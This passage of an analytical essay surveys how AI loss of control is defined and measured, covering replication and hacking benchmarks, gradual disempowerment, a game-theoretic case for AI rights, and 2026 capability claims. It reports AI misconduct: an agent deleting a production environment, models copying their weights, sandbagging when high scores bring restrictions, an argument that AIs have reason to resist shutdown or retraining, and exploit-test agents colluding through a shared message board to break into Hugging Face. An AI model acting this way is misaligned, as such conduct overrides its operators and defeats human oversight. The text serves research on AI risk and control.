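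In November 2026 OpenAI proposed its own hybrid. *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that the proposal builds on an essay from eight days earlier, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress.

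The thresholds would be based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction, and OpenAI calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". If a model assigns probability P to a passage of n tokens, its perplexity on that passage is P^(−1/n). A model that gave each token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8.

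According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 2^−24. If one splits it into 8 tokens and the other into 12, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predict the sentence equally well. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to agree on which text to use. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI published, because the figures come from its internal code.

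To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Monitorability bears much more directly than perplexity on whether people could stop an AI. The order of the two tests is the weak point, because a specialised hacking model could predict ordinary prose badly and so never reach the threshold that triggers the monitorability check.

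### Degrees of losing control

Laws and frameworks that refer to loss of control define it differently. Stix and colleagues compared definitions and found that some require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a "sufficiently capable" one. The *International AI Safety Report* implies that control would be very hard to regain, but the EU's Code does not. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts an AI merely behaving contrary to its instructions as loss of control.

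The same incident might count as a loss of control under some of these definitions but not others. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that received a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. Under the senators' wording this could be a loss of control, since the agent went beyond what its operators intended. It would not be one under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because engineers restored the service. Whether the Code's definition applies depends on what "reliably" means, since people could shut the agent down but had not managed to direct it.

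Stix and colleagues propose degrees instead of a single line. They place scenarios on one axis for severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and another for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then distinguish:

- **Deviation**, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain;
- **Bounded loss of control**, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost;
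- **Strict loss of control**, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The Amazon outage would presumably be a deviation. The earlier example of an AI that kills 50 million people before soldiers stop it would be a bounded loss of control. Strict loss of control is closest to the outcome Bostrom feared from a DSA. The scale is useful because it lets an official take a small failure seriously without claiming it threatens civilisation.

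The boundaries are rough. Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a proxy when they plot twelve scenarios from the literature, and they take the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control from the US government's threshold for national-level events. But economic damage is a poor measure of whether people can intervene. A software error might cost billions and be fixed the same day, while an AI that copied itself onto forgotten servers might cost nothing for years. The scale also leaves out human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues consider too uncertain to include, so it has no obvious place for the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument, in which people may survive but permanently lose their power. It also doesn't cover "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight.

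### What the tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured replication and hacking. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto other computers, obtaining money and computing power, and keeping the copies running. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. The benchmark contains 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to solve tasks in 15 of the families within ten attempts.

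That scoring rule makes a large difference. A model needs only a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Ten attempts are a fair test for an AI that can fail without being noticed and try again, but the 6.7% figure is more relevant for one that people would shut down after its first failed theft.

Bengio and colleagues report similarly uneven AISI results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both models did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on other tasks. Models at the time could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require. In a separate laboratory experiment, a model given the opportunity copied what it had been led to believe were its own weights to a new server.

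AISI later found that success on its replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. An average over separate tasks does not give the chance that a model could replicate in the real world. Suppose replication takes five stages. If a model succeeds 60% of the time at each, independently, it gets through all five 7.8% of the time. If it always succeeds at three and never at the other two, its average is also 60%, but it never replicates.

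To test whether a model can link its skills, AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs in spring 2026, and later 6 of 10 runs succeeded. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, the success rate per step would have risen only from 96.3% to 98.4%. Small gains in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails at a long attack into one that usually succeeds.

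Ten runs are too few to be sure there was any gain. If the true success rate were 45% both times, ten runs would still produce 3 or fewer successes about 27% of the time and 6 or more about 26% of the time. The evidence that a model could finish at all is stronger. The network had no human defenders who might notice an intruder and cut it off, so the test measured skill against fixed defences.

Tests on real software avoid part of this problem. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (CNA, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The flaws were real, but the figures come from OpenAI,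 people chose the targets, and finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. The same ability also helps defenders, since Mozilla has begun to publish fixes that make Firefox harder to attack.

A low score on a capability test may be less informative than a high one. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored worse when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI treats the best performance it can get from a model as a lower bound on the model's ability, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That is prudent, but a model good enough at situational awareness and deception could in principle make every other capability test unreliable. Those two abilities therefore deserve testing first, even though neither does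 damage alone.

### Five abilities, one plan

A developer who has a score for each ability still needs to know how dangerous the abilities are in combination. Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the riskiest scenarios would involve several dangerous capabilities together, and called for research on which combinations would be worst. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed interactions between capabilities among the reasons it is hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed.

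If a plan requires an AI to deceive its monitors, escape, earn money, copy itself and defend its new servers, it can fail at any of the five steps. An AI that completes each step 90% of the time, with independent results, would complete the whole plan 59% of the time (0.9^5), so a model that looks alarming on every test would still fail about two times in five. If it completed each step only 60% of the time, it would fail more than nine times in ten.

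Now suppose that any one of five abilities would be enough for a catastrophe, and that a developer considers a model safe if it succeeds at each less than 20% of the time. A model that scores 19% on each test passes them all. But if it attempted all five, again independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.81^5, or about 65%, so passing every test narrowly gives little assurance. The same scores can therefore exaggerate or understate the danger, depending on whether a catastrophe requires all of the abilities or only one.

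Real abilities are rarely independent. A model that is good at predicting how people behave will probably be good at both deceiving monitors and recruiting helpers. If all five steps of the plan depended on the same skill, so that the AI succeeded at all of them or none, its chance would be close to 90% instead of 59%. Correlation lowers the total chance when there are separate routes to catastrophe. If those routes all depended on the same skill, the model that scored 19% on each test would have a total chance close to 19%, because the attempts would tend to fail together.

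Outside help can matter even more. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, a hired worker or another AI may supply an ability the model lacks. Suppose a plan requires five steps, and a model is 90% reliable at four of them but only 10% reliable at the fifth, defending its servers. The plan would work less than 7% of the time. Hiring an accomplice who never fails at that step would raise the chance to 66%, even though a test of the model alone would still find the weakness.

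The number of attempts also matters. An AI with a 1% chance of success has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Karnofsky's population of several hundred million AIs could easily make that many attempts, unless early failures led people to shut the rest down. A capability score cannot show whether this would happen, because that depends on how quickly people detect a failed attempt and what they do next.

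Stix and colleagues set aside thresholds and the way capabilities combine because they think researchers understand too little about how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They advise officials to work on the setting in which an AI operates, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take, all of which people can already change. In the five-step plan, an AI without access to a payment system would find it much harder to rent servers, however well it did on a test of earning money.

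The advice can be followed without predicting which ability will prove decisive. But Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AIs wider access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AIs have, or could get, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. This state resembles Carlsmith's "global vulnerability condition", except that Carlsmith was concerned with AIs that choose to seek power. Restricting permissions also becomes less effective as AIs get better at persuasion, because an AI that lacks access to the payment system can persuade an employee to grant it.

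## 2024 to 2026: objections to defining danger as the ability to win

Stix and colleagues advise officials to monitor what an AI can access as well as what it can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had already based a general view of AI on a similar idea. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025) compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades, and they reject the idea that a superintelligence could overcome everything that slows other technologies down.

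### Capability that does not become power

Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of the confusion about AI on the word "intelligence". They propose splitting it into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), where capability is skill at tasks and power is the ability to change one's surroundings. A system can become much more capable without gaining power, and they want policy to focus on the step from capability to power, when people decide what an AI may control.

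*The mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that a common definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, confuses it with power. By that definition, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. These political examples are better evidence than the elephant Davis had used to make a related point. According to the essay, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain as a whole became powerful partly because it had many people like him.

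One reader replied that intelligence can matter a great deal without being the only thing that matters, since nobody with an IQ of 70 is likely to become president. The reader also pointed out that AIs can copy themselves and share what they learn, so one AI is already something like a group. The reply has some force, but a group of AIs would still lack a president's legitimacy. They might not need it everywhere, because authority over a computer network often consists of a password, which they could steal much faster than they could win the trust of 100 million voters.

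Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasise limits that no AI can remove by improving its own design. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the spread of a technology into four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, early adoption, and adapting organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. Self-driving cars took decades because developers had to learn from driving on real roads. Factories had to reorganise before they got the full benefit of electricity.

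Physical experiments limit how much faster thinking can speed up research. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, and seven of those years go on growing cells, treating patients and waiting to see whether they recover, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need seven years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. If a fraction s of a project's time cannot be shortened (0.7 in this example), the greatest possible speed-up is 1/s. MIRI's reply to Davis described AI scientists who could do a century's thinking in an hour, but they too would need at least seven years to develop this drug.

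The same formula gives a very different result for software. If an attacker can write, test and use code entirely on a computer, s might be 0.01 and the work could go 100 times as fast. The limit on physical experiments is therefore a good argument against Bostrom's story of an AI that suddenly builds molecular machines, but a poor one against the possibility of an AI breaking into networks.

### The dispute over adoption

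Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote the most prominent reply. He regards recursive self-improvement as a central point of disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better design would not remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved.

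They also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI could gain little advantage from two of Bostrom's six superpowers, strategizing and social manipulation. Alexander objects that there is no reason evolution on the African savannah would have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, and that better tools will improve people's forecasts too.

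Their prediction about persuasion is narrow. An AI that beat skilled debaters would be evidence against their general view but would not disprove the prediction, because winning a debate is easier than getting an engineer to hand over a password when he could lose his job for it. The comparison between an AI and people with AI tools assumes that the tools will help the people using them. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs that people would rely on for advice are among those trying to defeat them.

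The dispute over how fast people are adopting AI is partly about what to measure. People who think adoption is fast often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million, and that having access to a product is different from changing how one works. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and the share who used it to help with a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

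Radiology is their favourite example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Ethan Zuckerman reported in Prospect that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

These figures describe AI use up to 2025 and will soon be out of date. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. That is logically correct, since a slow start is compatible with either view.

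The larger difficulty is that figures for average use are weak evidence of whether an AI could win a conflict, because the danger may depend on the least careful organisation rather than on what most firms do, as productivity does. Suppose 200 organisations run important networks and each has an independent 2% chance of giving an AI unsupervised control. On average only four will do so, which is very slow adoption, but there is a 98% chance that at least one will. An AI developer can also use its own models for its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change. And an AI that steals access, like the hacking system, doesn't need anyone to adopt it.

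Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer to the last point. They think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Their claim that adoption is slow could be true even if they are wrong about control, and they say that a reader can accept one claim and not the other.

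These arguments support judging AI by its power and concluding that no AI will soon have enough of it to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as a useful concept, but they do not deny that an AI with enough power would be dangerous. They are planning an early warning system to detect when AI agents cross capability thresholds, and they regard crossing them as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects. This is close to Sotala's position that what an AI can do depends partly on what people let it control. They disagree with Bostrom largely about how much power an AI could take for itself. Slow institutions are a real obstacle for an AI confined to laboratories and hospitals, but for one that can act through software, much of their case depends on their optimism about control.

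Many proposals for preventing a dangerous superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Narayanan argues that this would make society less resilient, and that keeping AI from most people would make any shock more sudden.

### Losing without an opponent

*The mistake of conflating intelligence* argues that the danger is automated firms outcompeting everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, without any single AI outthinking the world. People could then lose their influence even if nobody attacked them.

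In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive catastrophes, which are quick, overt takeovers, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms and weaknesses build up until some trigger pushes society past the point of recovery. For example, fake messages might teach people in a city to ignore emergency warnings, while repeated cyberattacks leave hospitals without reliable records and automation reduces the tax revenue that pays for repairs. A long power cut that the city would have survived ten years earlier might then cause it to collapse. None of the AIs involved could have defeated the city, and they might have had different owners and no common purpose.

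Barrett and colleagues distinguish between active and passive loss of control. The loss is active if an AI behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by disabling its monitor. It is passive if people stop exercising meaningful oversight. This could happen at a bank whose managers approve all of an AI's recommendations unread because reading them would take too long, even if the AI is completely obedient.

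*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, describes how civilisation as a whole could lose passively. Krueger had earlier proposed prepotence with Critch. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. If AI can replace people in all three, the incentive to serve people weakens.

| | What it needs from people now | What could change |
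|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and customers who spend their wages | Firms produce with machines and sell mainly to other automated firms |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and some public consent | The government taxes AI companies and relies on automated police and administration |
| Culture | People to create ideas and pass them on | AIs produce and spread most ideas, including ones that harm people |

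Ordinarily, the economy, the state and culture can correct one another. If automation made most people poor, voters could demand that the state tax the automated firms and share out the money. But if the state got nearly all its revenue from those firms and no longer needed citizens as workers or soldiers, it would have less reason to listen to them. AI-made media might also persuade people that nothing was wrong. All this could happen without anyone intending it, as each firm or ministry chose the cheaper or better service.

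Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 20%. People are then twice as rich as before, but they control only a fifth of what is produced. If their share falls to 5%, they are half as rich. People lose influence first, while most of them may feel that things are going well.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales connects these cases with the difference between "power over" and "power to". A conqueror gains power over other people, but people can also lose the power to shape their lives without anyone gaining power over them. For instance, AI could make the world too complex for them to understand well enough to steer. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is about power over others, so a test for it would not detect such a loss.

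### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and define control without mentioning AI. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. This definition concerns whether people can still get what they want, such as food or friendship, and treats control of machines as a means to that. They observe that a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

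They list four things that anyone in control needs, which a country trying to feed its population can illustrate:

- **Goal-setting.** The country must be able to choose its aim and change it, for example by deciding to protect farmland after a drought.
- **A control loop.** It must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, again and again.
- **Requisite variety.** This term from cybernetics means having enough ways to respond to whatever gets in the way, such as spare lorries when a railway closes.
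- **Aligned goals.** The ministries, farms and shops involved must want things that are compatible enough for the plan to work.

AI could damage any of these. If the food ministry received thousands of AI-written crop reports every day and many were false, it could no longer tell where food was short. Its control loop would fail at the sensing stage, and people might go hungry. Nobody would control the food supply, including the AIs. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control because AI has disrupted something, even if no AI has taken over. Conversely, people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI.

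The definition helps officials work out where to look for a failure, but it is too broad to mark the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Chin and colleagues say that losses of control in their sense can result from AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time. They handle this breadth by asking who has lost control and at what level. A shopkeeper who cannot get deliveries for a week has lost control of something, but her country may still be governing itself well. To serve as a test of catastrophe, the definition would also have to require that the loss affects humanity's most important goals and that people cannot recover from it.

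### Whether people could reverse the drift

The best reply to the case for gradual disempowerment also rests on the possibility of recovery. Carlsmith argued that people can correct harmful AI more easily if it does not seek power, because it will not resist. If voters dislike what automation has done to their country, they can tax it, restrict it or switch it off. Gradual disempowerment becomes permanent only if something prevents them from doing so.

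Competition between companies, rather than an AI, could take control away from humans. Suppose ten rival companies have replaced their managers with AI and each earns 10. If all ten went back to human managers, each would earn 9, but its owners would value the restored human control at another 3, for a total of 12. A company that went back alone would earn only 4, because its rivals would undercut it, and humans would still not control the industry as a whole. Every owner would therefore prefer that all ten go back, but none will go first. A law binding all ten could solve the problem, but if the rivals were countries, there might be nobody to enforce it.

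The drift could also weaken people's means of reversing it. A general strike works because employers lose money when people stop working, but they would lose almost nothing if machines did nearly all the work. Protests have sometimes succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd, and automated police might not refuse. People would keep these means during the early stages, when reversing course would be easiest, so the reply is stronger as a case for acting then than as reassurance that people can wait until the harm is obvious.

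Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence assumes that everyone agrees on what to do, so it would not cover the ten companies. A finding that no AI could defeat humanity would therefore not guarantee that humanity will stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI can gain, and strengthening people's influence. These measures would matter even to someone who worried only about a takeover, because an AI that could not defeat an army today might be able to defeat one that had let AI take over its logistics and communications.

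### Why an AI that could win might not fight

An AI might be able to win a war and still do better by avoiding it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein base a proposal for AI rights on this possibility. They consider AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason about what people will do, and have "moderate power". Such AIs have some chance of escaping or ending human control, but all-out conflict is risky for them. Salib and Goldstein contrast them with low-power systems, which people can reliably control, and high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity.

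They think the law now pushes moderately powerful AIs and people towards conflict. An AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law will back that decision. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and anyone who might help the developer is a potential enemy.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack by people includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them, while an attack by AIs is any strategy that stops people from pursuing their goals. Each cell shows the value to people first and the value to the AIs second.

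| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **People ignore the AIs** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs do not attack, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of these payoffs, which reflects the assumption that striking first is better than defending.

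Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and because it would benefit AIs only at people's expense.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs, as corporations can. A single contract to keep the peace would be worthless, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce millions of small bargains. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and an AI that attacked would lose all the later ones.

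The effect depends on how much trade is worth. Suppose each side gains T from trade if neither attacks, so peace is worth 3,000 + T. Attacking a peaceful opponent still brings 5,000, so peace is the better choice only if T is above 2,000. The last column of the table shows the highest probability a side can assign to being attacked and still do better by staying peaceful.

| Gain from trade (T) | Value of peace to each side | Best choice if the other side is peaceful | Highest tolerable chance that the other side attacks |
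|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | Attack | None |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | Attack | None |
| 2,500 | 5,500 | Stay peaceful | 33% |
| 7,000 | 10,000 | Stay peaceful | 83% |

War is still possible in the last row, despite the gains from trade. If each side is sure the other will attack, attacking is the better choice, because it yields 1,000 rather than nothing. But people and AIs no longer have to distrust each other by default, and the more they gain from trade, the more they can suspect each other and still keep the peace.

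Most of the gain from trade lies in the future, so trade deters an AI from attacking only if the AI also expects to be around to receive that gain. If trade brings each side 500 a year and has a 90% chance of continuing from one year to the next, each side's expected total is 500/(1 − 0.9), or 5,000. With a 70% chance, the total is only about 1,670, which is too little to prevent an attack. A developer that replaced its models every few months would undermine the arrangement, unless the models cared about what their property could achieve after they were gone.

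### When an AI has no reason to bargain

The argument fails if the AI is strong enough. Suppose an AI could be sure of a payoff of 5,900 by attacking, whatever people did. To keep it peaceful, trade would then have to be worth more than 2,900 to the AI. But an AI that powerful could probably make most of what people had to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that high-power systems may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. Contracts would not restrain such a system either, since no court could make it pay.

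AIs that are certain to win a war may still prefer a deal, because war is costly, but they would not let people keep more than the war would cost the AIs. In the earlier example of humans and AIs dividing resources worth 100, people could have kept up to 15, because war would cost the AIs 5 and they had only a 90% chance of winning. If the AIs were certain to win, people could keep at most 5. If the war would also cost the AIs only 0.01, people could keep at most 0.01. An overwhelming advantage therefore makes people's best possible deal almost worthless, even if the AIs are willing to negotiate.

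Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to reach this point later than their abilities suggest, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can inspect ten warehouses in an hour or spend the hour on research worth $1,000. Each inspection costs it $100 in lost research. If a person will inspect a warehouse for $20, the AI should hire the person, even though the AI is faster at inspections. By this reasoning, people could have something to sell to AIs that were better than them at everything.

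The example shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they own. An AI might gain more by using people's land, water and electricity for data centres than by paying people to do inspections. The example also assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for 20 cents an hour and had robots to spare, it would have the copy do the inspections.

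Peaceful trade could also change the balance of power. An AI that starts with moderate power could spend its earnings on processors and factories until it could attack humanity with little risk to itself. People who foresaw this might want to attack while they could still win, just as an AI in Sotala's scenarios might attack early because it feared a stronger rival. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to today's bargain.

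The ability to win is therefore not enough reason for an AI to fight, as long as war is risky and people have something it wants. Neither condition holds in the extreme case Bostrom described, so the bargaining argument doesn't justify confidence about an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. The argument applies to the weaker systems that concerned Sotala and Carlsmith, and the danger from those systems depends partly on what the law allows people to offer them.

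A lasting peace might also end in the kind of drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If AIs began with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while people's grew by 3%, AIs would own about half of everything after 30 years. This could happen even if every trade were voluntary and made both sides richer.

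## 2026: high scores, real incidents and what they show about the tests

Until 2026, arguments about AIs powerful enough to threaten people or bargain with them relied mostly on imagined systems. Two events that year provided real cases for both kinds of test. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers when they were supposed to be working separately on test problems. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose scores on tests of general ability revived the argument over whether AGI had arrived.

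### The scores behind the AGI claims

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to claiming that OpenAI had created AGI. At the launch on 3 September, he said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

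The most disputed score came from a test that *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced for the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. An agent enters a turn-based environment, like a simple video game, and receives no instructions. It has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the environment responds and plan its moves. People can solve every environment. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study of 458 participants that set the human baseline. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.50%, according to R&D World.

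ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table includes an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with scores from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

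| Model | Set-up | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own run, with reasoning preserved and conversations condensed | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI rested its claim on the higher score, and adds that the company revised five published figures after the launch. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had earlier accepted settings like OpenAI's as fair, as long as nobody had developed them for this test and every customer could use them. The higher score is also relevant to what an AI could do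 in the world, because people have little reason to erase a working agent's reasoning after every move.

By November the choice of harness mattered less. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same list gives GPT-6 99.95%, so these figures are comparable to the higher of Astra's two scores. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reported that Astra had also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

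ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels, but ARC Prize did not claim that it was AGI, because the environments are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. A rule that the player discovers on one move there still holds on the next. Opponents in a conflict can change the rules once they realise they are losing, so a perfect score would not show that an AI could defeat them.

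Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, also dissented, though he called his judgement very tentative (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). He thought Astra was impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of its environments, which he had long argued AI should do. But he did not accept the result as proof of AGI, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of failures on open-ended tasks.

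Astra's results on office work give him some support. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Under OpenAI's Charter, an AGI has to be highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The scores suggest that Astra doesn't meet that definition, but settling the matter would require human scores on the same tasks. The dispute is therefore partly about what "AGI" means and partly about how Astra would behave outside tests.

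### One ability rated Critical

OpenAI could decide how to release Astra without settling that dispute, because no level in its *Preparedness Framework* depends on whether a model is AGI. The company gave Astra its first Critical rating for cybersecurity, which is only one of the abilities that could bring power. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests skill at building working attacks. According to OpenAI, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI then gave only a small group of vetted users access to the most dangerous capabilities.

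The rating had a practical consequence, unlike the argument over AGI. But it does not mean that Astra would win a conflict, since defenders can use Astra too. Marcus noted a report on X that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier systems but easier to align. If the report is right, these properties matter more than the puzzle scores for whether people could stop such a model.

Neither kind of test would have given much warning of the attack two months earlier. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under official conditions that same month. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to Sol. The research model may have been more capable than Sol, but OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical for cybersecurity.

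### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts other people's AI models and datasets. The fullest account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers the week from 7 to 13 July. Two of the researchers are at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and the third is at Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

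That week OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. The test's makers estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared system. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack.

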